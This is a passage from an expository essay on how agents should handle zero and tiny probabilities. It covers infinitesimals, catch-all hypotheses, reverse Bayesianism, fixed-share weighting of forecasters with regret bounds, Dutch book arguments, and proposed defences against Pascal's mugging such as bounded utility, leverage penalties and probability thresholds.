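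These replies make a good case that infinitesimal probabilities are consistent. But if the tosses follow Williamson's timetable, a defender of these probabilities has to accept that a one-second delay, or merely which coin is tossed, can double the probability of an endless run of heads. Easwaran objects that the hyperreals draw too many distinctions. Intuitively, A′ is more likely than A, while B is neither more nor less likely than either. Numbers on a single scale can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

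Hájek objects that infinitesimals are "ineffable", since anyone who writes δ for a probability can't say exactly which infinitesimal it is. Easwaran acknowledges that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined a particular system of hyperreals in 2004, which weakens this objection. His own argument is about physical agents. If standard real numbers describe everything physical about an agent, some function must turn that description into the agent's probabilities. Standard set theory without the axiom of choice can't prove that any function from real numbers to nonstandard hyperreals exists, and Easwaran thinks it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is that complex. A defender of infinitesimals could answer that some physical quantities are hyperreal, but would need support from physics.

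### Whether these zeros block learning

Infinitesimals make little difference to an agent that has to learn. Evidence with an ordinary positive probability can't raise a zero probability, and as Easwaran points out, it can't raise an infinitesimal to an ordinary probability either. Multiplying δ by a likelihood ratio of a trillion gives another infinitesimal. In both cases, only evidence that was at least as improbable, such as a report of the dart's exact position, could make a single point likely.

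Real instruments give ranges, and ranges can have positive probability. If a camera locates the dart to within a millimetre, the agent can become nearly certain that the dart is in that millimetre, even though every point in it still has probability zero. QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist learned the coin's rate in the same way. A zero on a single point is much less harmful than a careless designer's zero on acid, because acid can, with positive probability, cause readings that the agent then has to misinterpret.

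A zero in these cases doesn't mean that the agent considers the event impossible. Easwaran represents an agent's beliefs with a set of possibilities and conditional probabilities, in addition to unconditional probabilities. That set includes the point at 1/4 but no impossible points. It also lets the agent refuse Skyrms's bet, which the agent may lose and can't win, even though the bet's expected value is zero. Conditional probabilities can be meaningful even when the condition has probability zero. Hájek argues that, given that a uniformly random dart landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is a half, although dividing the unconditional probabilities gives 0/0. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) presents a counterexample to existing proposals for using this extra information to compare zero-probability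 events, so how to rank them remains unsettled.

Regularity is also hard to reconcile with ordinary learning. An agent that sees a die land on an odd number and updates in the usual way assigns probability zero to an even result, so regularity can at most apply to priors. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek rejects regularity even as a norm for rational belief, arguing that it conflicts with Bayesian decision theory.

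When an exact hypothesis matters, the designer can give it an ordinary positive weight. Suppose a prior puts 1% on a coin always landing heads and spreads the other 99% evenly over all possible rates of heads. Under the even spread, the probability of n heads in a row is 1/(n + 1). After 98 heads in a row, the exact hypothesis and the even spread are equally likely, and after 9,800 the exact hypothesis has a probability of 99%. The designer can give positive weight to a countable list of exact rates, but not to every possible rate.

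### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

All these schemes assume that someone can specify the hypotheses in advance. For the rest, Shimony proposed a *catch-all* hypothesis, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true. It can reserve probability for a cause that nobody has imagined, but nobody knows its likelihood, which is a weighted average over unspecified hypotheses h:

P(E | catch-all) = Σ P(E | h) × P(h | catch-all)

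De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* reviews several philosophers' objections to the catch-all. Wesley Salmon called its probability utterly intractable, while Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggested giving it an indefinite probability or none. Shimony himself restricted calculations to the hypotheses under investigation.

The example of a cleaning robot shows how much of the calculation can still be done. The robot starts with 5% reserved for "something else". A technician then mentions acid, and the robot moves 2 of the 5 percentage points to this new hypothesis. When the floor finish bubbles, the robot puts the probability of bubbling at 90% under acid and 0.1% under coffee, ink or mud. It has no such probability for the 3% left in "something else", so the table gives both extremes.

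| Stage | Coffee | Ink | Mud | Acid | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technician mentions acid | 60% | 25% | 10% | Not listed | 5% |
| After dividing the reserve | 60% | 25% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| After bubbling, if "something else" never causes it | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| After bubbling, if "something else" always causes it | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 36.8% | 61.3% |

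The odds of acid against coffee are 30 to 1 in both cases because they don't depend on the unknown likelihood, but the probability of acid could be anywhere from 37% to 95%. Considering only the named hypotheses, as Shimony recommended, would give 95% and hide this uncertainty.

The initial 5% also needs a justification, and critics say no principled one exists. A track record can provide a rough figure. If 10 of the robot's last 200 stains had causes that nobody had listed, 5% is a reasonable estimate, provided unlisted causes keep occurring at about the same rate.

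### When the list grows

Without a reserve, Bayes' rule would leave acid at zero. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a separate rule for this situation in 2013, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between its old probabilities stay the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

The probabilities of coffee, ink and mud would all shrink by the same factor to make room for acid, but the rule doesn't determine how large acid's probability should be. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains that a modeller can also represent such discoveries by setting aside an event for what the agent does not yet understand and dividing that event as discoveries occur. This lets the agent reason about its ignorance beforehand. The robot with a 5% reserve has a reason to test a stain before mopping it, even though nobody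 has mentioned acid.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement, which splits an old possibility, from expansion, which adds one outside the old list. In their example, someone thinks the film a cinema will show is twice as likely to be in German as in French. They have considered only thrillers and comedies, and then realise that the film could be a drama. Reverse Bayesianism keeps that ratio unchanged. This seems right if the two languages are equally common among dramas, but if the person knows that this cinema's dramas are nearly all French, the probability of French should rise relative to German.

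Steele and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not generally require the rule, because a new possibility can change how the old ones relate to each other. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also argue that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. Their example is a mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time and changes their methods and beliefs without learning that anything has happened. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates changing the list of possibilities from later assigning probabilities, and argues that the first step needs its own theory before any rule about ratios can apply.

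De Canson defends the reserve against this approach. In her view, the space of possibilities was complete from the start, and an agent that thinks of a new one has only become able to distinguish it within the catch-all. The reserve has a practical advantage for an agent that must act before it thinks of the new possibility, because the reserve can already influence its decisions. But the film example is a problem here too, because a viewer who had reserved probability for other genres would still have to reconsider the probabilities of German and French if they had not expected those genres to be mostly French.

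Someone who mentions a new possibility may have a motive for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a person designing a contract for a counterpart whose characteristics the designer can't observe. The counterpart may reveal characteristics the designer had never considered. The paper requires the designer to give positive probability to at least some of these new characteristics. It applies reverse Bayesianism only to those the designer can't rule out, because the counterpart may have chosen strategically what to reveal.

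## Minimum weights on beliefs that are updated

A positive prior guarantees only that a hypothesis starts above zero. Evidence can then halve its probability every round. If the world changes and the hypothesis becomes correct, under Bayes' rule it takes as much evidence to restore the probability as it took to reduce it. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) attributes the slow recovery of very small weights to the multiplication in the update.

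Suppose a cleaning robot combines two forecasts of how much dirt it will find each day, weighting them by Bayes' rule from even odds. Forecaster A assumes normal office use and forecaster B assumes building work. For 1,000 rounds, A gives what actually happens twice the probability that B gives it, so B's weight falls to 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. Then the builders arrive, and B gives what happens twice the probability that A does. The two weights are equal again only after another 1,000 rounds. Until shortly before then, the robot predicts almost exactly as A does, and its log-loss is about 0.69 nats a round higher than B's, for a total of 693 nats (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). If the first phase had lasted about 1,075 rounds, ordinary computer arithmetic would have permanently rounded B's weight to zero.

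The ln(1/w) bound on log-loss still holds here, but it only compares the robot with whichever single forecaster did best overall. A and B did equally well over the 2,000 rounds and the robot matched them, but it would have done far better by following A first and B afterwards.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy that later work calls *fixed share*. It keeps one weight for each of d forecasters, starting at 1/d. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) analyse in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, each round has four steps:

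1. Combine the forecasts, using the current weights p_j.
2. Observe the loss ℓ_j of each forecaster j.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(−ηℓ_j) and rescale, so that the weights add up to one again: v_j = p_j exp(−ηℓ_j) / Σ p_i exp(−ηℓ_i).
4. Take a share α of every weight and divide the total equally: new p_j = (1 − α)v_j + α/d.

The learning rate η sets how strongly one round's losses affect the weights. With log-loss and η = 1, exp(−ℓ_j) is the probability that forecaster j gave to what happened, so the third step is Bayes' rule. The fourth step keeps every weight at α/d or more. A forecaster that gave zero probability to an event that happened therefore starts the next round with weight α/d, whereas Bayes' rule alone would eliminate it permanently.

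With α = 0.01 and two forecasters, the floor is 0.5%. At the floor, the odds against B are 199 to 1, and eight doublings would reverse them. B actually recovers slightly sooner, because its weight settles near 1% during the first phase and the sharing step keeps adding to it after the change. Its weight passes 50% in the seventh round after the change.

| Rounds since the change | B's weight under Bayes' rule | B's weight under fixed share |
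|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10^−301 | 1% |
| 4 | About 10^−300 | 19% |
| 6 | About 10^−299 | 49% |
| 8 | About 10^−299 | 79% |
| 500 | About 10^−151 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

Keeping a minimum weight makes forecasts slightly worse while nothing changes. Before the builders arrive, the robot keeps about 1% of its weight on a forecaster that gives events half the correct probability. This adds about 0.005 nats of loss a round, or 5 nats over 1,000 rounds. Over all 2,000 rounds, fixed share loses about 15 nats more than following whichever forecaster is better at the time, while Bayes' rule loses 693 more.

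Each forecaster's minimum weight falls as more forecasters are added. With 100 forecasters and the same α, the minimum is 0.01%, and recovery from there takes about 14 doublings. The shares don't have to be equal, though. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026) sets them in proportion to the prior, so every weight stays at or above a fixed fraction of its starting value, and forecasters that seemed more plausible at the start have higher minimums.

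### Projection onto a minimum weight

A designer could also adjust the updated weights only when one drops below the floor. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) introduced this method. After each update, the agent replaces its weights with the closest set, measured by relative entropy, in which every weight is at least the floor, α/d. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) describes the calculation. The agent raises each weight below the floor up to it and shrinks the others by a common factor. If that pushes another weight below the floor, the agent raises that one too and rescales the rest again.

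If three forecasters have weights of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% and the floor is 1%, projection changes the weights to 89.2%, 9.8% and 1%. Fixed share with the same floor gives 88.3%, 10.6% and 1.1%, so it also moves weight to the second forecaster, which was already above the floor. The three weights move by a total of 1.8 percentage points under projection and 3.4 under fixed share. Robinson and Herbster prove that, from the same starting weights and with the same minimums, projection always moves less in total. This matters if the weights are holdings in an investment portfolio and every trade costs money.

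The two methods protect the agent about equally well. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved "essentially the same" bounds for both when each loss is between 0 and 1. Suppose there are ten forecasters and the best one changes four times in 10,000 rounds. With the settings that make each bound smallest, the total loss under fixed share exceeds that of the best sequence of forecasters by at most about 480, and under projection by at most about 450. A lower bound in *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) implies that no method can guarantee an excess of less than about 137 in this case.

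### Regret when the best forecaster changes

*Regret* is the loss an agent suffers compared with the best rival strategy chosen in hindsight. Here the rival strategy follows one forecaster at a time and switches k times in T rounds. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, treat fixed share as a mixture over all such sequences of forecasters. The ln(1/w) bound then applies to each sequence, whose prior weight is at least:

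w = (1/d) × (α/d)^k × (1 − α)^(T−1−k)

The first factor is the chance of starting with the right forecaster. Each switch contributes a factor of α/d, and each round without a switch contributes 1 − α. Setting α to k/(T − 1), the actual rate of switching, gives the lowest bound:

regret ≤ (k + 1) ln d + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k

Each of the k + 1 stretches adds ln d to the bound for identifying its forecaster, and the other two terms account for locating the switches. For ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 57 nats with five switches and 432 with fifty. In the robot's case, with one switch, it is 10 nats, rising to 26 if α is 0.01, 20 times the actual rate of switching.

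A wrong α increases log-loss in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the best value in hindsight is one in 1,000. By a bound that Koolen and de Rooij credit to Monteleoni and Jaakkola, an α ten times too high adds at most 6.7 nats per 1,000 rounds, and an α ten times too low adds at most 1.4. Setting α too low is therefore better by this measure than setting it too high, but only down to a point, because the bound becomes infinite at α = 0. A low α also slows recovery, and log-loss doesn't count the harm from an accident that happens in the meantime.

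The agent can learn α as it goes. Koolen and de Rooij's *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes a method that puts a prior on α and updates it from the data. The extra loss compared with the best α in hindsight grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the computing time grows quadratically. A constant α that is right on average may still be wrong at particular times. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* points out that heavy sharing spreads weight needlessly in calm periods, while light sharing leaves too much weight on outdated forecasters after an abrupt change.

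Some changes restore an earlier state. Robinson and Herbster give forecasters that did well in the past a higher minimum weight than the rest, so that the agent can quickly return to them. With 500,000 forecasters and 40 switches in 4,000 rounds, fixed share's bound on the extra loss relative to the best sequence of forecasters is about 762 nats. If that sequence uses only five different forecasters, Robinson and Herbster's bound is about 545 nats.

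### Results on real forecasts

The bounds cover the worst case, so they don't show how much a minimum weight helps in practice. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) used fixed share to combine several forecasters of hard-drive failures. With quarterly forecasts, every setting with a share of at least 1/T beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 log units. The best sequence with three switches, chosen in hindsight, beat it by only 355. Fixed share could do better than that sequence because it averages forecasts, while the sequence uses one forecaster at a time. Switching to whichever forecaster had the best record so far did 58 log units worse than the best single forecaster.

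*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied a variant of fixed share to UK inflation. One of its three forecasters used data on individual shop prices. Before 2020 this forecaster did worse than a simple forecast from past inflation at every horizon from 1 to 24 months, and afterwards it did better at nearly every one. The combined forecast relied mainly on the simple forecast before 2020 and roughly matched its accuracy. It then moved weight to the shop-price forecast, whose weight peaked in 2023, and beat the simple forecast at all 24 horizons. Because each extra forecaster raises the regret bound, Chen and colleagues did not give a minimum weight to every conceivable forecaster, but first tested whether each candidate had ever outperformed the others over some stretch of time.

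### The objection from conditioning

A Bayesian can object that the sharing step changes probabilities without evidence. An agent *conditions* on evidence when it adopts the probabilities it already held conditional on that evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. David Lewis proved that an agent who follows any other updating rule is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* extends the theorem to evidence that may be false, so it applies even to agents with unreliable sensors.

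The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Lewis's argument with an agent who gives a claim T a probability of 20%, and gives another claim S a probability of 50% if T is true. On learning T, however, the agent will move S to 60%. In Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), a bookmaker exploits this with three bets:

- The agent pays 2 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if T is true.
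- The agent sells, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if S is true and counts only if T is true.
- If T turns out to be true, the agent buys a $1 bet on S for 60 cents.

If T is false, the agent loses 2 cents. If T is true, it gains 8 cents on the first bet and loses a total of 10 cents on the other two, whether or not S is true, so it again loses 2 cents.

Fixed share is even easier to exploit if each weight is the probability that a forecaster is permanently right. Suppose B's weight is 1% and both forecasters make the same prediction for the next round. The round gives no evidence about which is right, but with α = 0.01 the sharing step raises B's weight to 1.49%. A bookmaker can buy a bet that pays $100 if B is right from the robot for $1 before the round and sell it back for $1.49 afterwards. The robot loses 49 cents whether or not B is right.

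The agent loses only if it places the bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. That is a weak defence for a trading program with a published update rule. Even without bets, the robot would be planning to become more confident in B for no reason.

### Fixed share as exact conditioning

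A better reply is that the weights are probabilities for which forecaster to follow in the next round. Koolen and de Rooij describe fixed share as a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state, here the forecaster to follow, changes at random from round to round. After each round the state stays the same with probability 1 − α, and otherwise the model draws a forecaster at random from all d, possibly the same one again. Conditioning on the latest outcome gives the weights v_j. The probability of forecaster j in the next round is then (1 − α)v_j + α/d, which is the sharing step.

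The bookmaker's trick now fails because the first bet is on whether B is the one to follow in this round and the second is on whether B is the one to follow in the next, so buying the second doesn't cancel the first. The probability that B has been the right choice all along has no floor and can keep shrinking towards zero.

Bayes' rule without sharing is the same model with α = 0. Koolen and de Rooij note that this gives probability zero to every sequence with more than one forecaster. A robot that updates this way is certain in advance that the best forecaster will never change. Such certainty goes against Cromwell's rule, which therefore favours fixed share over plain updating in a changing world.

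### When the reply fails

The reply works only if the thing in question can change. The best forecaster for an office can change when builders arrive, but a particular stain doesn't change between being acid and not being acid. If the robot applies a floor to the acid hypothesis, it will keep raising the probability of acid after test results have ruled it out, and the bookmaker's trick will work again. A designer who worries about a faulty test should include the chance of a fault in the probability of each result, as in the earlier example of the misread coin toss.

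Koolen and de Rooij justify the model's prior by its regret bounds, which hold for any data. They don't treat it as a belief. Forecasters normally predict the data without generating it, so there may be no true sequence of forecasters to have beliefs about. The regret bounds are enough for an agent that uses the weights only to make forecasts. With log-loss and η = 1, all its forecasts are conditional probabilities from one joint distribution, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply to bets on the outcomes at those odds. The agent would need a further reason to bet on the weights themselves.

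Projection has no such defence yet, because Robinson and Herbster left open whether it has a Bayesian interpretation. Its regret is close to that of fixed share, but this doesn't show whether it is coherent.

A designer might also raise a weight by hand after a surprise that the model didn't cover. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) discusses a looser requirement for agents that had no prior probability for the evidence they receive. It must be possible to extend their old probabilities to cover that evidence so that conditioning on it gives their new probabilities. A robot could meet this requirement if it had never considered whether the best forecaster might change, but not if it had already given such a change a probability of zero, because any extension would keep the zero.

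## Pascal's mugging: when a small probability controls the decision

An agent that keeps a small weight on an unlikely forecaster loses a little accuracy. The loss can be much greater when the agent multiplies that weight by a utility, because a large enough utility can make a probability of one in a billion outweigh everything else the agent knows. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger exploits this.

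### The threat and the offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger.

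A short program can compute this number, so the universal prior does not make the threat improbable in proportion to its size. The magic powers make the hypothesis many bits longer, which greatly reduces its probability, but by nowhere near a factor of 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that reasons this way. Unless the probabilities of such scenarios cancelled exactly, tiny differences between them would determine everything the AI did. A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI would do so only if something in its design led it to. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution and asked his readers for one.

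*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its value, then raises this to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to keep the larger promise. The mugger then claims to have magic that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has this power and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, more than the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Unlike Pascal's wager, the deal involves no infinite values.

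### When the agent pays

Let c be the cost of paying, x the payoff the mugger claims, and p(x) the amount by which paying raises the probability of that payoff. An agent that maximises expected utility pays if:

p(x) × x > c

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might be just as likely as refusing to cause the deaths, which would make p(x) zero. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. If so, p(x) is slightly above zero, and the mugger only needs to name a large enough x.

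Suppose a designer sets a floor ε on p(x). The agent then pays whenever x is greater than c/ε. With a floor of one in a billion and a cost of 5, the agent pays whenever the mugger claims more than 5 billion. A mugger who knows the floor can calculate this threshold in advance.

Infinitely many rival hypotheses can't all have a probability above the same floor, but claims of different sizes don't have to be rivals. The single hypothesis "This stranger can and will deliver whatever he promises" covers every x. If an agent gives it any fixed positive probability, p(x) can't fall below that probability, however large x is. The philosopher Peter Baumann suggested that Pascal's confidence in the mugger should fall as the promise grows. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the same magic would produce any amount, so the probability depends on whether the mugger has the magic.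 This objection is hard to answer under Cromwell's rule, which forbids the agent to give unlimited magic a probability of zero.

The table shows the expected value of paying under four assumptions. In the first three columns of results, a claim of one billion has a probability of one in a billion. The last column keeps the flat floor but caps utility at 100 million. Paying costs 5, so the agent pays wherever the expected value is above 5.

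| Claimed payoff x | Flat floor | p(x) falls as 1/√x | p(x) falls as 1/x | Flat floor, capped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 32 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10^18 | 1 billion | 32,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

A falling probability therefore protects the agent only if it falls at least as fast as the claimed payoff grows. With payoffs capped at 100 million, a claim at the probability floor of one in a billion has an expected value of at most 0.1, so the agent rejects every such claim.

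### Expected utilities that have no value

An agent can have the same problem without meeting a mugger. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* gives the example of an agent that has a universal prior and values each happy life equally. For each number m, the agent considers the hypothesis that the universe is a program that reproduces everything it has observed and then simulates a happy life m↑↑↑m times. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the hypothesis has a prior of roughly 1/m times a tiny constant. Its utility grows far faster than m, so the agent's expected utility, which sums prior times utility over every m, has no finite value.

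de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved a general version. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utility depends on its sequence of perceptions and is *computably unbounded*, which means that for any number, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above it.

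The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs produces when it halts. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with all the agent's observations so far and then supplies perceptions worth at least as much as the program's output. The probabilities of these environments have computable lower bounds, so the reciprocals of those bounds are also computable. The utilities therefore exceed the reciprocals infinitely often, which gives infinitely many environments for which probability times utility is at least 1. Expected utility is a sum that includes all these terms, so it can't converge.

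The expected utility of every policy is therefore plus infinity or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded below, the same argument shows that expected utility is minus infinity or undefined. It can't be both plus and minus infinity, so it must be undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because the environments in the proof fit all past observations.

According to LessWrong, people sometimes misread the theorem as a proof that any agent with an unbounded utility function is inconsistent. The result also depends on the prior, so it may not apply to an agent that excludes some computable environments. It does not apply to the version of AIXI whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. De Blanc also considers it questionable to define utility over perceptions, since that is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. The theorem does not imply that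 an agent should pay a mugger, because an agent cannot compare expected utilities that are undefined.

The theorem does show that blocking each mugger separately isn't enough. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. A prize of $x has probability 1/x, so every prize contributes $1 to the expected value. An agent wouldn't pay $5 for a chance at any single prize, but the prizes together have infinite expected value. If the probability of the kth prize were divided by k², and the casino paid nothing in the remaining cases, the expected value would fall to about $1.64. An agent with an unbounded utility function therefore needs a prior under which the sum of p(x) × x is finite, which is a stronger condition than a limit on each term.

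### Bounded utility

A bound on utility stops the sum from growing without limit and doesn't require changing the agent's beliefs, but the designer has to choose the bound and the probabilities together. A bound of 100 million guarantees that a claim's expected value stays below 5 only if the claim's probability is below one in 20 million. If a mugger convinced the agent that the probability was one in a million, the offer could be worth up to 100 and the agent would pay.

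The bound also applies to honest warnings. Suppose spending 5 would remove a one-in-100-million chance of losing 10 billion. The precaution is worth 100 without the bound but only 1 with it, so the agent does nothing. The agent would also choose a certain 100 million over a 99.9% chance of 10 billion. A smoother limit on utility leads to similar choices once payoffs are large enough.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that a bound can also make a decision depend on distant events. If the bound applies to the total value of the world and the world is already close to it, nothing the agent does can add much. If the bound is 100 million units and the world already contains 99,999,998, no rescue could add more than 2. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be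 trivial because life went well in remote galaxies long ago. They are even more sceptical of a lower bound, since additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

A designer could instead try making the agent risk-averse. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, the agent transforms probabilities with a risk function r, so a probability p of a payoff y is worth r(p) × u(y), where u(y) is the payoff's utility. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if u has no upper bound, the mugger can still make this product as large as they like. If risk aversion makes r(p) a million times smaller, the mugger can offset that by promising a payoff with a million times the utility.

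### Penalising or excluding large claims

The economist Robin Hanson proposed reducing the prior probability of hypotheses that put the agent in an unusually influential position. If 3^^^^3 people exist and only one can decide the fate of all the others, an agent has about one chance in 3^^^^3 of being that person. The probability it assigns to the mugger's claim then falls about as fast as the number of victims grows, so the expected number of victims stays bounded.

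According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" might affect hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. The penalty grows with the number of people at stake. If an astronomer could save 8 billion people by reporting an asteroid, the prior would be one in 8 billion, but ten independent observations that each favour the hypothesis by 10 to 1 would make it more likely than not. In general, an agent needs about one such observation for each digit in the number of people. The number in the mugger's threat is far larger than 3^^^3, and even writing out 3^^^3 would take more material than there are atoms in the known universe. The penalty therefore leaves the mugger's claim with a positive probability, but no evidence an agent could gather would make it likely.

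The penalty also assumes that the agent could have been one of the people affected. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises the possibility that a mugger could threaten beings that matter morally but can't act, so the agent couldn't have been one of them. Yudkowsky considered a different penalty, on hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. It would prevent the mugging from working, but would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less memory to simulate than real galaxies.

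The solution called *dogmatic* is to choose a prior that makes large effects improbable in proportion to their size and gives infinite ones a probability of zero. A stricter designer could assign zero to every claim of an effect above some finite limit. This protects an agent from muggers who make enormous claims, but the zeros violate Cromwell's rule, and even a stranger who rearranged the stars couldn't convince the agent that such a claim was true.

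Critics also call this motivated reasoning, because it bases a conclusion about the world on the wish to avoid an awkward decision. Defenders reply that all learning rests on some assumption that evidence can't justify, such as the preference for simple hypotheses. That comparison supports the penalty on large effects better than it supports the zero probabilities, because a preference for simplicity still allows evidence to establish a complicated hypothesis.

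### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent can also keep its beliefs but ignore very improbable outcomes when making decisions. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for nothing. A person lives only once and can't repeat an unlikely gamble often enough to expect a win. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* lists Kosonen among other philosophers who favour ignoring small enough probabilities.

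With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal would ignore the offer whatever the mugger promised. The agent can still obey Cromwell's rule, as long as it stores and updates the original probability and rounds it down only when choosing an action. If evidence later raises the probability above the threshold, the agent will start to act on it.

If an agent ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, its decisions depend on how it divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a chemical has a three-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion. An agent that treats "an explosion" as a single outcome considers the risk. If it lists four equally likely kinds of explosion, each has a probability of 0.75 in a million and the agent ignores them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no theory that ignores possibilities below a threshold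 can avoid this problem. Barrington adds that such an agent is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below the threshold. If a fleet of robots using this threshold made a billion decisions a year, each with a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, they would cause about 100 deaths a year, and no robot would give up anything to reduce the risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version, *tail discounting*, that doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold. It then compares the expected values of what remains and uses the extremes only to break ties. In the explosion example, if all four kinds were the worst outcomes, they would fall at the same end of the ranking and the agent would count them together. But Cibinel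 (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind, even one whose threshold varies with context, either produces fanatical decisions of its own or leads to cyclic preferences, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Nicholas Smith has a more practical argument for thresholds. People and computers can't calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule of rational choice must allow some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that the threshold would need a margin too. If an agent may ignore probabilities below ε, it may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. A designer could stop this by making the threshold exact, but would then need another reason for choosing it. Limited precision alone justifies only a very low threshold in a computer, since ordinary arithmetic can represent probabilities far smaller than the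 one Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise.

Kaczmarek proposes a principle based on how far-fetched a possibility is. In one of his examples, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic for pocket change. In another, a warlord offers to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, yet he would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits what he already believes about the weather, whereas magic fits only models of the world that he considers almost certainly false. His principle allows an agent to ignore an outcome that occurs only in such models.

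This principle explains why many people treat the two offers differently, and it wouldn't make an agent ignore every small risk. Kaczmarek admits that the warlord could be lying, so the principle only stops muggers from making up for an implausible story by increasing the reward. It also depends on the agent having good models. Kaczmarek notes that people once believed sailors could fall off the edge of the world, and an agent with a seriously mistaken model of physics could dismiss a real danger as far-fetched.

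### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like an improvement. After accepting 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

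A theory is *reckless* if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability would be better than the sure one. It is *timid* if a slight reduction in the probability of some payoff can outweigh any finite increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight". It is *non-transitive* if it ranks A above B and B above C but doesn't rank A above C.

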